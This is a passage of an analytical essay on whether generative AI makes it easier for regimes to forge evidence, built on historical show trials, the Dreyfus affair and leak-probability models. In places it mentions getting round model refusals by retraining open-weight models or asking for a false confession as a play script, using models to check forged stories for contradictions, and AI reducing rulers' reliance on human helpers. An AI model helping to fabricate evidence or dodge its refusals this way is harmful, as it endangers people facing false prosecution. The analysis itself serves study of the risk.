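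If the guards' hours count towards the cost of evidence, AI saves only about a tenth of the total. In the earlier example, a production cost of 30 made forging worthwhile up to a 35 per cent chance of exposure. Cutting that cost by a tenth, to 27, raises the threshold only to 36.5 per cent. But if the regime would have locked the person up anyway, guarding them is part of the punishment and doesn't count towards the cost. AI then cuts the work from 488 hours to 16, a fall of 97 per cent. That is close to the earlier example's drop from 30 to 1, which raised the threshold to 49.5 per cent.

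The right count depends on why the regime is holding the person. A government that wants a critic in prison for ten years would pay for the guards in any case. But China seems to have held the eight people who were released without charge in large part to make the recordings, and in cases like theirs a synthetic confession could in principle replace the detention as well.

A regime that fakes a confession without detaining the supposed confessor leaves him free to deny it. Lam Wing-kee returned to Hong Kong on bail in June 2016 and told a press conference that police had scripted his confession. The following month, state television responded with more footage from his detention, including shots of him reading a book and getting a haircut. With a good generative model, the police could have made such footage without ever detaining him. But Lam could still have disputed it, and people who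 knew him could have compared him with the video. A regime that wants people to believe a confession therefore has a reason to keep the person in custody even when it no longer needs him to record one.

Interrogation also produces things that a video cannot. Dewar points out that a Soviet suspect had to name accomplices as well as admit his own guilt, and that interrogators showed one prisoner's statement to the next to break him. A synthetic statement could also break a prisoner who believed it, but it could not replace the confessor in an open courtroom. Televised confessions of the kind in the Chinese study fell to two in 2017, when Chinese courts seemed to be releasing more videos of defendants confessing during their trials. Those videos require a defendant who will cooperate in person.

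### Was cost the limit?

The Soviet terror of 1937 and 1938 is strong evidence that the expense of staging confessions was not what held regimes back from false convictions. While a few dozen defendants prepared for the Moscow show trials, the police shot or exiled hundreds of thousands of other people without trial, according to Dewar. Interrogators were under pressure to meet a quota, and nobody outside would see the files, so the confessions did not have to be convincing. In August 1938 the party newspaper Pravda reported the trial of officials in Yaroslavl for forcing people to describe accidental mistakes at work as sabotage and "wrecking". The regime was then looking for scapegoats, so its account of their crimes may not be fully reliable, but the method it described was quick and would have worked on almost anybody with a job.

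False proof therefore already took little work where nobody was going to examine it, but false proof for an audience took a great deal. In Prague the security service arrested 220 people in connection with Slánský but put only fourteen on trial, after three years of work. China broadcast about one high-profile confession a month on television from 2013 to 2016. Safeguard Defenders estimates that the total number of televised confessions, including those of petty criminals, may run to hundreds or thousands. A state with a large police force and its own broadcaster could evidently sustain the practice, at least in a simple form.

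The expense and skill needed to fake evidence probably mattered most to local police chiefs and prosecutors who wanted to convict a troublesome journalist but had no film crew, team of interrogators or talent for forgery. They could not have made a convincing recording before, but now they can make one in a day. This is an inference from what the tools can do, since the makers described in Generative Propaganda were campaigning, not preparing court cases. If it is correct, the change will show up less in major political trials than in ordinary prosecutions of little-known people.

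Even a perfect recording needs a court that will admit it and a story that fits around it. Regimes that control their judges already have the court, but the story is harder to supply, as the Slánský case shows. In November 1951 the Czechoslovak security service obtained a letter offering an unnamed leader help in escaping to the West. Czech exiles working with American intelligence in Germany had written it in the hope that Slánský would defect, but he never received it. Stalin had been demanding Slánský's arrest for thirteen days, and Gottwald had delayed. Gottwald agreed after he saw the letter and heard a recording of Radio Free Europe, an American-backed station, transmitting the code phrases mentioned in the letter. Anyone could easily have forged the letter, but the broadcast persuaded him that it was real, and a forger would have needed a radio station to fake the broadcast.

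Today a forger could generate both the letter and the recording, but not the memories of people who were listening to the radio that night. Each added exhibit must also be consistent with the others. Ten forged messages make 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and a thousand make 499,500. A language model can write the thousand messages in minutes and check them for contradictions, but it can compare them only with the genuine records the police hold. The suspect's friends, employer and telephone company may have records that the police lack.

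## Insiders who expose forgeries

Friends, employers and telephone companies can contradict a forged exhibit only after a prosecutor has produced it. The people who make, file or approve the exhibit see it much earlier and usually know more about it. The Dreyfus affair, which divided France from 1894 to 1906, is one of the best-documented cases of insiders exposing a forgery.

### The Dreyfus affair

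In September 1894 a cleaner at the German embassy in Paris, who also worked for French military intelligence, handed over a torn-up note offering French artillery secrets to the German military attaché. The General Staff decided the writer was Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish artillery officer from Alsace. The case rested on his handwriting, although one expert the army consulted doubted that it matched. The war minister also secretly sent the judges a file that the defence never saw. A court martial convicted Dreyfus of treason, and the army shipped him to Devil's Island, a penal colony off the coast of South America.

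Georges Picquart took over the intelligence office in 1895. The next spring a torn letter-card from the attaché to another French officer, Major Ferdinand Esterhazy, turned up in the embassy's wastepaper. Picquart found that Esterhazy's handwriting matched the note of 1894. When he told his superiors, they instructed him to keep the two cases separate, sent him away from Paris on inspection duties and finally posted him to Tunisia. In October 1897 the chief of staff ordered him towards the dangerous frontier with Tripoli, but the general commanding in Tunisia found the order odd and forbade him to go beyond Gabès.

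Major Hubert-Joseph Henry, one of Picquart's subordinates, had meanwhile been adding forged evidence to the file. In the autumn of 1896 he took a genuine letter from the Italian military attaché to his German colleague, kept the heading and the signature, and glued a new text between them. In the new text the Italian promised to deny that he had ever dealt with Dreyfus. Dreyfus had been convicted two years earlier, and Henry made the letter to keep the case from being reopened. For a while this worked. One war minister described the letter, without showing it, to a senator who doubted Dreyfus's guilt. The minister's successor, Godefroy Cavaignac, read it aloud in parliament in July 1898. Picquart, who had by then confided in a lawyer, publicly offered to prove that it was a forgery, and the government had him arrested.

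Cavaignac believed the letter was genuine. He wanted the file in good order, so he had Captain Louis Cuignet, an officer on his staff who also thought Dreyfus guilty, go through it again. On the evening of 13 August, working by lamplight, Cuignet noticed that the ruled lines at the top and bottom of the sheet were a different colour from those in the middle.

A September 1898 account in The Spectator gives Cavaignac the credit and adds that investigators then traced the agent who had brought in the attaché's other papers. The agent had never handled this letter, which Henry had entered in the files with a vague note about its origin. When Cavaignac questioned him on 30 August, Henry first vouched for the letter and then admitted that he had written it. According to Rapport's *The Slippery Truth of the Dreyfus Affair* (2025), Henry killed himself the next day in a military prison outside Paris,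 after writing to his wife and drinking a good deal of rum.

Even this did not free Dreyfus. France's highest court annulled his conviction in 1899 on other grounds, finding that Esterhazy had written the original note and that the judges of 1894 had seen a secret document. A second court martial then found Dreyfus guilty again. The president pardoned him, but the high court did not exonerate him until 1906. Picquart became minister of war the same year.

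Picquart had much stronger evidence than Cuignet, since he had found the real spy. But he took it to men who had staked their careers on the conviction, and they could dismiss him as a partisan of Dreyfus. Nobody could say that of Cuignet, who had been told to confirm the file and expected to do so. His discovery led to a confession within seventeen days. Screening officials for loyalty therefore doesn't entirely protect a regime from exposure, because loyal officials also check evidence, and their superiors believe them.

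The French Republic was not an authoritarian state, though. Picquart's lawyer could take the story to a senator, newspapers could print it, and a court could overrule the army. In a dictatorship, the minister who received Cuignet's report could have burned the forged letter and promoted Henry. The affair shows that insiders can discover a forgery under almost any government, but exposing it requires institutions that many governments have abolished.

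### The arithmetic of silence

A simple formula shows why the number of insiders matters. Suppose that each of n people has the same chance p of talking in any given year, and that each decides independently of the others. (This p concerns one person's talking, whereas the p in the earlier inequality was the overall chance of exposure.) The chance that all of them stay silent for t years is

(1 − p)^(nt)

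If each person who knows about a forgery independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, a forgery known to 40 people has about an 87 per cent chance of leaking within five years (1 − 0.99^200). With two people, the chance is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99^10).

In the earlier example, forgery was worthwhile for the regime up to a 35 per cent chance of exposure when production was expensive, and up to 49.5 per cent when AI made it nearly free. If every leak led to exposure, an expensive forgery could involve at most eight people and a cheap one at most thirteen. With these numbers, needing fewer helpers matters far more than saving money, because a regime that needed 40 helpers would not gain from forgery even with free tools, while one that needed two would have gained even at the old price.

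### What is the chance that someone talks?

The 1 per cent is invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure in order to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could not stay secret. His formula for the chance L that a conspiracy of N people fails within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year. Grimes uses it as the rate of a Poisson process, a standard model for rare, independent events. For 40 people over five years, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking per year, his formula gives 81 per cent instead of 87.

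To find p, he took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders and used a period of about six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, he used 6,700 people and 25 years. For misleading forensic work at the FBI, he used 500 people and six years. The resulting yearly chances were about 4 in a million for the first two and 245 in a million for the third. He adopted the lowest, to favour conspirators as much as possible.

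The table shows the chance of a leak within five years, calculated with the simple formula from these estimates and from the invented 1 per cent.

| People who know | p = 1% | Grimes's highest estimate | Grimes's lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 40 | 87% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 46% | 1% |

Grimes's figures deserve little trust, and critics attacked them soon after publication. They imply that a police forgery involving 40 people would already be fairly safe from exposure, so a regime would gain little by cutting the number to two. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) points out that counting the whole staff of the National Security Agency assumes that even the janitors knew the secret. If only 300 people did, the same calculation gives a p one hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large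 headcounts because they produce a low p, which suited his argument about moon landings, but this choice is unhelpful for a question about small groups of policemen.

The other main bias runs the opposite way and could make Grimes's estimate too high, because his sample leaves out conspiracies that never came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to a study of toupees that counts only those bad enough to notice. Grimes acknowledged the possibility but thought his other choices outweighed it. Three cases, all American, are too few to tell whether he was right. Robbins adds that none of them was a plot by ten or twenty people.

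Grimes also made a mathematical error. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016) noted that when conspirators died off over time, Grimes's curves for the chance of exposure eventually fell, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, supplied the proper formula for groups that change in size. His conclusions did not change, because they had assumed groups of constant size.

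The formula has another oddity even when the number of conspirators is constant. Its inner part can never exceed 1, so a conspiracy of any size needs at least three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of failure. Grimes estimates that a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would take 3.7 years to reach that point, whereas the simple formula, with the same p, gives less than two.

### Why insiders do not decide independently

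Both formulas assume that each person decides whether to talk independently of everyone else. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) allows the number of conspirators to grow but keeps this assumption. It poorly describes a police state, where the same fear keeps everyone quiet. After a ruler falls or a powerful minister loses his post, many people may suddenly talk at once.

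Suppose instead that the next five years are equally likely to be a time of fear, in which each insider has a 0.1 per cent chance of talking each year, or a freer time, in which each has a 1.9 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent. With 40 insiders, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent in the first case and 98 per cent in the second. Averaged over the two cases, it is 58 per cent, well below the 87 per cent for independent insiders. With two insiders, the average is about 9 per cent, almost the same as before. Shared fear thus already protects large conspiracies, so a frightening regime gains less from cutting the number of insiders than the simple formula suggests.

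An insider who is willing to talk also needs proof, someone outside to give it to, and a reason to think it will do some good. Picquart talked to his superiors for months, and the only result was his own transfer. A technician who has seen a generated recording may have only his word unless he kept the prompt or an early version of the file.

### Who still has to know

Generative tools can replace some helpers completely. A voice model removes the need for an actor, and a language model removes the need for a scriptwriter who knows the target's habits. But most of the people involved with an exhibit do something other than make it. In a typical prosecution, somebody orders the evidence, and an officer enters it in the file and notes its source. A witness tells the court that he made the recording or found the phone, and an expert may certify that nobody has altered it.

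Not all of these people need to know the truth. The head of a unit could generate a voice message and put it on a seized phone for an honest officer to find and an expert to examine in good faith. Only the head would know, and he might have given the order himself. But the people he deceived would still handle the evidence, and any of them might notice signs of forgery, as Cuignet did. Henry's forgery went undetected for less than two years, though very few people knew about it. If two people had known, each with a 1 per cent chance of talking per year, the formula would give about a 4 per cent chance of a leak over that time. The forgery was exposed because Cuignet examined the paper by lamplight, not because anyone leaked it.

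If a forger tells the officer and the expert, either may talk, and if he deceives them, either may find him out. AI makes deceiving them easier, since a generated letter has no glued strips with mismatched lines, but it does not give the exhibit a chain of custody. Even if a machine had written Henry's letter, the agent who had never carried it would have been just as much of a risk to the forger.

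An English case suggests that one person may now be enough to attempt a forgery. In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into an officer who had allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The force took the officer off frontline duties, made no arrests and began working with prosecutors. An AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases*, calls it the first known British case of its kind.

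The allegation remains unproven, and the force did not say who noticed the material or describe it. It could be anything from an invented witness to a real statement that the officer had a chatbot rewrite. A second Derbyshire inquiry became public in October. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the police watchdog is investigating a senior detective for allegedly using Copilot to form and justify decisions in criminal investigations. It does not mention a link between the inquiries. Only 0dev's *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* explicitly distinguishes them. It is a short summary on an obscure website, but it fits the difference between the allegations.

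It is clearer how the detective's case came to light. Derbyshire police reviewed the detective's use of AI internally and referred the matter to the watchdog on 23 June, and investigators are now examining thirteen months of Copilot use. The force had approved Copilot for tasks such as drafting reports, provided officers did not enter sensitive data, so it had rules to compare the detective's conduct against. Again, we know only about cases that somebody noticed, and a police force that wanted forged evidence would not run such a review, or would use it to find out who had been careless.

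### AI companies as witnesses

When an officer uses a commercial AI service to forge evidence, the company becomes an insider that the police did not choose. It can hold a record of the account, the request, the output and the time. Suppose a prosecutor produces an email that a dissident supposedly sent in 2024, and the company's records show that the same text was generated in 2026 for an account in the capital. Those records would be better proof than most human insiders could offer, and the regime may be unable to arrest the people who provide them.

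Companies sometimes publish what they find. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that some of their claims had spread far enough for officials to deny them. The operators had also set up a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Deceiving the staff limited how many people knew about the operation, but OpenAI still found it.

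That was propaganda aimed at foreigners. A forged exhibit would be harder to find, because an influence campaign leaves many accounts and posts to compare, while a forger may need only one request. A model might refuse to write a false confession but agree to write the same speech for a play. The company that runs the model would probably not connect the text with a trial unless somebody sent it the exhibit and asked. It would then have to search private conversations, which it may be reluctant to do, and it may already have deleted the logs. A company with staff or customers in the country may prefer to stay silent, and a domestic company may be under the government's control.

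Open-weight models remove the developer as a witness. The developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run the model on their own computer, so the developer receives no requests, keeps no log and cannot ban the user. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Some of the technologists Daepp and colleagues interviewed already worked this way, and a security service has more reason to do so and more money. The service still needs a technician to install and maintain the system, and that person is an insider with access to the files. But one trusted technician can serve a whole ministry, so the number of people who know does not grow with the number of forgeries.

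AI companies are therefore most likely to expose careless amateurs, such as a local officer with a subscription, and least likely to expose a national security service. The labour saved by using AI probably matters most to that local officer, who had no forgers before, but his higher risk of exposure partly offsets this benefit.

### Rulers who need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that the possibility of refusal has limited what they could order. That limit weakens if AI systems can do the work. The paper is about seizures of power, not trials, but its argument can be applied to forgery. A scriptwriter, a forger and a sound engineer each had a chance to refuse, delay or keep a copy, and on this argument software gives the ruler the same product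 without that risk.

People asked to help forge evidence may rarely have refused. The security service in Prague rewarded hundreds of officers after the Slánský trial. If cooperation was that easy to get, replacing these helpers removes only a weak limit on forgery. The limit is stronger where officials are less frightened, or where they expect the government to change within a few years and worry about who will judge them afterwards.

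Forging the evidence is also a small part of a political prosecution. People still have to arrest the defendant, guard him, present the case and pass sentence. Until AI can take over some of this work, a ruler who has automated the forgery depends on nearly as many people as before. They no longer need to know that the evidence is false, so they have less to reveal, but they can still refuse to take part. Some rulers may also prefer to have accomplices. On Shen-Bayh's account, a trial works by making officials go along with the story in front of one another. An official who helped to invent the evidence also has a personal reason to keep the regime in power, since he could go to prison if it fell.

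The objection most relevant to Henry's case is that a ruler with fewer insiders also has fewer people to warn him. If any ambitious officer can fabricate a convincing recording alone, a minister can no longer assume that the only forgeries he receives are the ones he ordered. Officers may invent plots to win promotion or to destroy a rival. Henry's superiors wanted proof against Dreyfus and did not look hard at what he brought them, and in July 1898 Cavaignac read Henry's forgery to parliament as genuine. Seven weeks later Cavaignac had to extract Henry's confession himself, and he resigned within days. A careful ruler would have someone check the files, and that person, like Cuignet, might expose a forgery.

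## What outsiders can check

Even if a ruler's officials all keep quiet, a false story may contain outside facts, meaning details that people beyond the regime's control can check. If it names a hotel, a date or a road in another country, for example, it may contradict a record kept there. Leon Sedov, the son of the exiled Soviet leader Leon Trotsky, saw the value of such facts after the first Moscow trial in August 1936. In *The Red Book*, his analysis of the trial, he wrote with heavy irony that one confession had greatly won him over because it contained factual evidence, which was rare in the trial.

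Regimes include such details because a confession without places or dates sounds invented. But each one adds risk. Suppose every invented detail has the same chance c of contradicting an outsider's record, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k details does so is

1 − (1 − c)^k

If each invented detail independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a contradiction, a story with ten invented details has a 40 per cent chance of at least one contradiction, and a story with twenty has a 64 per cent chance. People who tell the truth also get names and dates wrong, so a single mismatch does not prove fabrication.

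### The Hotel Bristol

E. S. Holtzman, a former Soviet trade official, gave the confession that amused Sedov. He was one of sixteen defendants accused of plotting with Trotsky to kill Stalin and other leaders. Trotsky had visited Copenhagen in November 1932 to give a lecture, and Holtzman testified that he met Sedov there, by arrangement, in the lounge of the Hotel Bristol. He said they then went to see Trotsky, who said that Stalin must be removed. The court sentenced all sixteen men to death. A week after the executions, the Danish newspaper Social-Demokraten reported that the Hotel Bristol had closed in 1917.

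In 1937 Trotsky's American supporters organised an inquiry, known as the Dewey Commission, under the philosopher John Dewey. Its members questioned Trotsky in Mexico, and smaller groups heard witnesses in Paris and New York. The Soviet ambassador in Washington refused to pass on an invitation to his government. The commission's *General Nature of the Charges* contains its work on Holtzman. The members focused mainly on whether Sedov had been in Copenhagen, since Holtzman said that Sedov took him to Trotsky and kept coming in and out of the room.

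Sedov was then a student in Berlin. His attendance book carried university stamps for 25 and 29 November, and he said he had sat an examination on the 26th. On 1 December his mother telegraphed the French prime minister from Copenhagen, asking him to let her son into France so that they could meet. Sedov's passport contained a French visa dated 3 December, the day after Trotsky left Copenhagen, and a French border stamp from the 4th. Another defendant, Valentine Olberg, had told the Moscow court that he and Sedov had planned to go to Copenhagen together but never went. Holtzman contradicted this a day later, and the prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky, asked neither man about the discrepancy.

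Much of the other evidence came from Trotsky's family and friends, who had reason to protect him. Sedov also said that he couldn't travel because his German residence permit had run out on 1 November, but the Commission's description of his passport gives the date as 1 December. Still, the family could not easily have faked the university's stamps or the French visa. The Commission concluded that Sedov was not in Copenhagen and that Holtzman did not see Trotsky there.

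### A café called Bristol

Five months after the trial, the Danish Communist newspaper Arbejderbladet argued that Holtzman must have confused the names of the Grand Hotel, across the street from Copenhagen's main station, and the Konditori Bristol, a café beside it. Esther Field, an American who had worked with Trotsky during his visit, told the Commission that there were shops between the hotel and the café. The Commission also pointed out that Holtzman said he had arranged to stay the night, which people do not do at a café.

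Holmström (2008) used old street directories in *New Evidence Concerning the “Hotel Bristol” Question in the First Moscow Trial* to show that Field was wrong. The 1933 edition, printed at the end of 1932, lists the hotel and the café at the same address. A museum photograph from June 1929 shows a large "Bristol" sign right next to the hotel's revolving door, and no hotel sign near it. The café moved along the street only in 1936. MacLeod (2010) objected on the blog *The Early Days of a Better Nation* that the only photograph in the pro-Soviet press put the café several doors from the hotel, but that picture dates from 1937, after the move.

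The directories establish where the café was and show that the Commission investigated this point badly. Holmström goes much further and argues that Holtzman told the truth. If the story were false, he says, the secret police must have invented a Hotel Bristol near the station and, by pure chance, a café of that name stood beside a real hotel there. But Holtzman never said that the hotel was near the station, only that he went straight from the station to the hotel. It is also quite possible that a scriptwriter remembered the old Hotel Bristol, because a Dane who grew up nearby testified that Russian naval officers used to meet in its restaurant. That scriptwriter would have chosen the same name without knowing about any café. The coincidence is therefore much smaller than Holmström suggests.

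The evidence about the café also doesn't show that Sedov was in Copenhagen. Holmström proposes that Sedov could have made the trip and returned to Berlin in time for the stamp on 25 November. Trotsky arrived on the evening of the 23rd, so that leaves one possible morning for the meeting.

Jones (2011), in *Some Comments on Sven-Eric Holmström's "New Evidence" Concerning the Hotel Bristol*, replied that a traveller would hardly mistake a cake shop for a hotel, and that Bristol was a common hotel name. He also said that a Danish syndicalist newspaper had described the supposed door between the two businesses as an iron fire door on the top floor. Holmström (2011), in *Reply to Mike Jones*, answered that the newspaper articles mention no such door, and that Jones had misread the directory when he claimed the hotel and the café had different owners.

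Holmström also withdrew his accusation that Trotsky had lied by denying any contact with Holtzman. Trotsky had acknowledged indirect contact, through Sedov, in a letter to the Commission. Other accusations remain. In the 1980s the historian J. Arch Getty found evidence in Trotsky's archive that Trotsky had written to opponents of Stalin inside the Soviet Union and approved an alliance with them in 1932, although he denied both to the Commission. Jones defends these lies as an attempt to save lives. They are a good reason to distrust Trotsky's word, but the stamps in a Berlin attendance book do not depend on it.

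### The flight to Oslo

The second trial opened on 23 January 1937, and foreigners began to check its main story within two days. Yuri Pyatakov, a senior industry official, testified that in December 1935 he had secretly flown from Berlin to Oslo on a German passport. He said he landed at about 3 p.m. and drove for half an hour to a house in a country suburb, where Trotsky gave him instructions. According to Time's *Old & New Bolsheviks*, published during the trial, the story was obviously absurd to people in Moscow. When Vyshinsky asked how the trip had been arranged, Pyatakov gave him a reproachful look and fell silent.

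On 25 January an Oslo newspaper reported that both local airports denied any civil landing in December 1935. Two days later Vyshinsky gave the court an official letter stating that Kjeller, an airfield near Oslo, accepted foreign aircraft all year. The letter showed only that a landing was possible. On 29 January Kjeller's director, after checking the customs register, told another Oslo newspaper that no foreign aircraft had landed there between 19 September 1935 and 1 May 1936. Konrad Knudsen, the Norwegian member of parliament in whose house Trotsky had lived, telegraphed this to Vyshinsky the same day. Vyshinsky did not confront Pyatakov with it, and the court sentenced Pyatakov to death.

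The Dewey Commission then tested the rest of the story. Knudsen's house was at least 86 kilometres from Kjeller by hilly roads, a drive of two hours or more. Knudsen's family swore that Trotsky never went out without them and had no visitors that month. Pyatakov's account fitted only 12 or 13 December, and Trotsky wrote two letters on each of those days. In one, he told a Norwegian politician that he and his wife were too unwell to travel to Oslo.

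The members also considered whether the confession could still be true. One newspaper had suggested that the aircraft landed on a frozen lake near a cabin where Trotsky spent a few days. But Trotsky was there from 20 to 22 December, which was too late, and the snow was too deep for the car Pyatakov said he took. Airport staff might have concealed a landing, but foreign aircraft were so rare in winter that many people would have noticed one. Concealing it also would not have shortened the drive.

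The director's evidence is the weak point, because he declined to sign a formal statement after consulting his superiors and referred Trotsky's lawyer to the newspaper interview. Holmström suggests that Pyatakov could have come in a Norwegian or military aircraft, used another airfield, or invented the whole trip, and concludes that "we don't know". That conclusion is fair if the register is the only evidence. But Trotsky's house was about two hours from Oslo, so no airfield near the city fits the half-hour drive.

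### After the exposure

The Dewey Commission published its verdict in September 1937. It found that neither Trotsky nor Sedov had conspired with the accused, and that this discredited both trials. *The Question of Confessions* says that the commission did not know whether the accused had committed other crimes or why they had confessed. It includes former prisoners' accounts of how Soviet police extracted false statements, but says that the commission's findings do not depend on any theory of the confessions. It also leaves open whether Pyatakov had overpaid two German firms, as he had confessed. A customs register can contradict a story about a flight, but it cannot show what a man did in his office in Moscow.

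Exposure abroad saved none of the accused. Holtzman was dead before the Danes pointed out the mistake, and the news from Oslo reached Vyshinsky in time but made no difference. In March 1938, six months after the Commission's verdict, a third trial ended with eighteen more death sentences. Defendants whose own courts ignore their evidence can still take it abroad, as jailed Turkish officers later did in a petition to the United Nations, but a foreign finding cannot force their release.

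It also failed to persuade many people who already sympathised with the Soviet Union. Arbejderbladet's explanation of the café became the foreword to the Danish edition of a pamphlet by Denis Pritt, the British lawyer who had vouched for the 1936 confessions. Sceptics could point out that three of the five members who went to Mexico belonged to a committee for Trotsky's defence. A fourth, Carleton Beals, resigned within days, complaining of his colleagues' "hushed adoration" for Trotsky. In February 1937 Arne Munch-Petersen, a Danish Communist, defended the trials before 3,000 workers in Copenhagen. Soviet police arrested him that July. According to Jones, they interrogated and tortured him for 25 days until he signed a false statement, which he withdrew once he had slept.

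The police did care about the criticism, though. Jones cites the historian Reinhard Müller, who found that interrogators later tried to close the gaps that foreign reports had exposed. They made newly arrested Communists, among them the German Hugo Eberlein, confess to links with Trotsky in Norway and with Sedov in Copenhagen. In the earlier inequality, the chance of exposure (p) was very high, but the loss from it (L) was small enough for the trials to continue.

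### The Reichstag fire trial

Three years before the first Moscow trial, outside facts had helped defendants more in Nazi Germany. Police arrested a Dutch labourer, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin, when fire gutted it on 27 February 1933. Prosecutors charged him together with a German Communist leader, Ernst Torgler, and three Bulgarian Communists, including Georgi Dimitrov. A waiter claimed to have seen the Bulgarians with van der Lubbe in a Berlin restaurant. Dimitrov, who largely conducted his own defence, showed that he was on a train from Munich to Berlin when the building burned. When he questioned the Nazi minister Hermann Göring in open court, Göring lost his temper and threatened him.

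In September 1933, just before the Leipzig trial opened, exiled Communists and their allies staged a counter-trial in London. An international panel of lawyers heard witnesses and concluded that there were grounds to suspect the Nazis themselves. Pritt, who badly misjudged the Moscow trial three years later, chaired the panel.

Some of the exiles' evidence was probably fabricated. A memorandum attributed to a conservative German politician, Ernst Oberfohren, blamed the fire on Göring and Joseph Goebbels. The writer Fritz Tobias later argued that Communist journalists in France had forged the memorandum. Many historians now think van der Lubbe acted alone, though the dispute continues. People outside a regime's control may also have reasons to lie, so their evidence needs checking too.

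In December 1933 the Leipzig judges convicted van der Lubbe, whom the state executed, and acquitted the other four for lack of evidence. They still blamed the Communists for the fire, so the counter-trial had evidently not persuaded them, but they would not convict these men without proof. On 24 April 1934 the government responded by creating the People's Court for treason and other political cases. Professional judges were a minority on its panels, and defendants could not appeal.

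### Golunov's flat

In 2019, Moscow police planted drugs on the reporter Ivan Golunov and published photographs of what they said was a drug laboratory in his home. Friends who had visited him said the pictures showed a different place, and the police had to concede that most of them did. Journalists took turns protesting alone outside police headquarters, because Russian law did not require a permit for a single protester. Three leading newspapers printed the same front page in his support. The interior minister ended the case within days.

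Golunov's friends lived in Moscow, within the state's reach, so they were not outsiders in the way a Norwegian airport director was. But they spoke up within hours, before anyone had reason to silence them, and Golunov was alive and not yet convicted. The plan also seems to have come from policemen rather than the country's leaders, so the leaders could abandon it without admitting to anything themselves. Pyatakov's confession, by contrast, was central to a trial that Stalin had ordered.

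### Which details could AI have repaired?

For each case, the table shows one false detail that the police could have fixed or supported with today's generative tools, and one fact that would still have been an obstacle.

| Case | What a tool could have supplied | What it could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel Bristol | A picture of Holtzman and Sedov in the lounge of a real hotel | The stamps in Sedov's attendance book |
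| Flight to Oslo | A passport page, or a letter in Trotsky's handwriting | A register without the landing, and a two-hour drive |
| Reichstag fire | A picture of Dimitrov at a table with van der Lubbe | Dimitrov's stay in Munich |
| Golunov | Drug equipment in a picture of his own flat | The absence of drug traces on his body |

Golunov's accusers would have gained the most. They had been inside his flat, so they could have used an image model to add jars and scales to a genuine photograph. His friends would have recognised the room and could only have denied that the jars had been there. Tests had found no sign that he had handled drugs, but a state laboratory could have issued a false report. The police would have needed another insider to sign it, but no foreigner would have obstructed them. His colleagues would probably still have protested, because they knew that he investigated corruption,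 but they would have lacked their best evidence.

In the Reichstag case, a fabricated picture would have supported the waiter's weak testimony, but it would still have conflicted with the evidence that Dimitrov had travelled to Munich. German police could have destroyed that evidence, so it protected Dimitrov only because the judges were willing to hear it. Van der Lubbe's friends in the Netherlands were safer witnesses because German police could not silence them.

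New exhibits might have weakened the prosecution's case in the Moscow trials. Time noted that the prosecution produced no document in Trotsky's handwriting, and a forged letter would have filled that gap. But a fake picture of Pyatakov's aircraft at Kjeller would have shown a registration number, a runway and the weather, which Norwegians could have checked against their own records. Each new exhibit increases k in the formula at the start of this section.

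### Checking the story first

A careful forger would use a language model to check the story for contradictions before anyone else read it. The 1936 scripts contained some that a model would probably find in minutes. The indictment dated the conspirators' alliance to the end of 1932, while Lev Kamenev, a leading defendant, dated it to the summer. Another defendant, E. A. Dreitzer, said he received a secret letter from Trotsky in October 1934 and passed it on "at once" to a man who said he got it in December. With a map, a model could also have worked out that the drive from Kjeller took two hours, and with a guidebook, that the Hotel Bristol had closed.

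A model could also help forgers get private facts right. The Dewey Commission heard from Victor Serge, a writer whom Soviet police arrested in 1933. An interrogator read him a statement, supposedly by his sister-in-law, that listed people he was in contact with. Serge knew none of them, so he realised the statement was forged and demanded to see her. The police then dropped it. A model with access to his letters could have listed people he did know.

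The model might recommend leaving out facts that outsiders can check. Holtzman could have said he met Sedov in Copenhagen without naming a hotel. But outsiders can also notice omissions. During Pyatakov's trial, Trotsky gave the press thirteen questions for him, including what name he had used on his passport, whether he had spent the night in Oslo and how he had explained his absence. Vyshinsky did not ask them, and the Commission counted his failure to ask about the passport against him. A vague story is harder to contradict, but it is less likely to persuade people who look closely.

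If a model's checks halve the chance that any one detail contradicts an outsider's record, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the risk of at least one contradiction in a story with ten details falls from 40 to 22 per cent. The regime with costly methods in the earlier example could accept a risk of up to 35 per cent, so the story would be too dangerous for it without the checks but acceptable with them.

Outsiders, however, have far more records than they did in 1937. Volunteers log the signals that aircraft broadcast, and commercial satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used leaked Russian phone and travel records to identify security officers who had followed Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. If such records raise the chance of a contradiction to 15 per cent for each detail, a story with ten details has an 80 per cent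 chance of failing. If a model halves the risk for each detail, the chance is still 54 per cent, which exceeds the 49.5 per cent limit for even a nearly free forgery.

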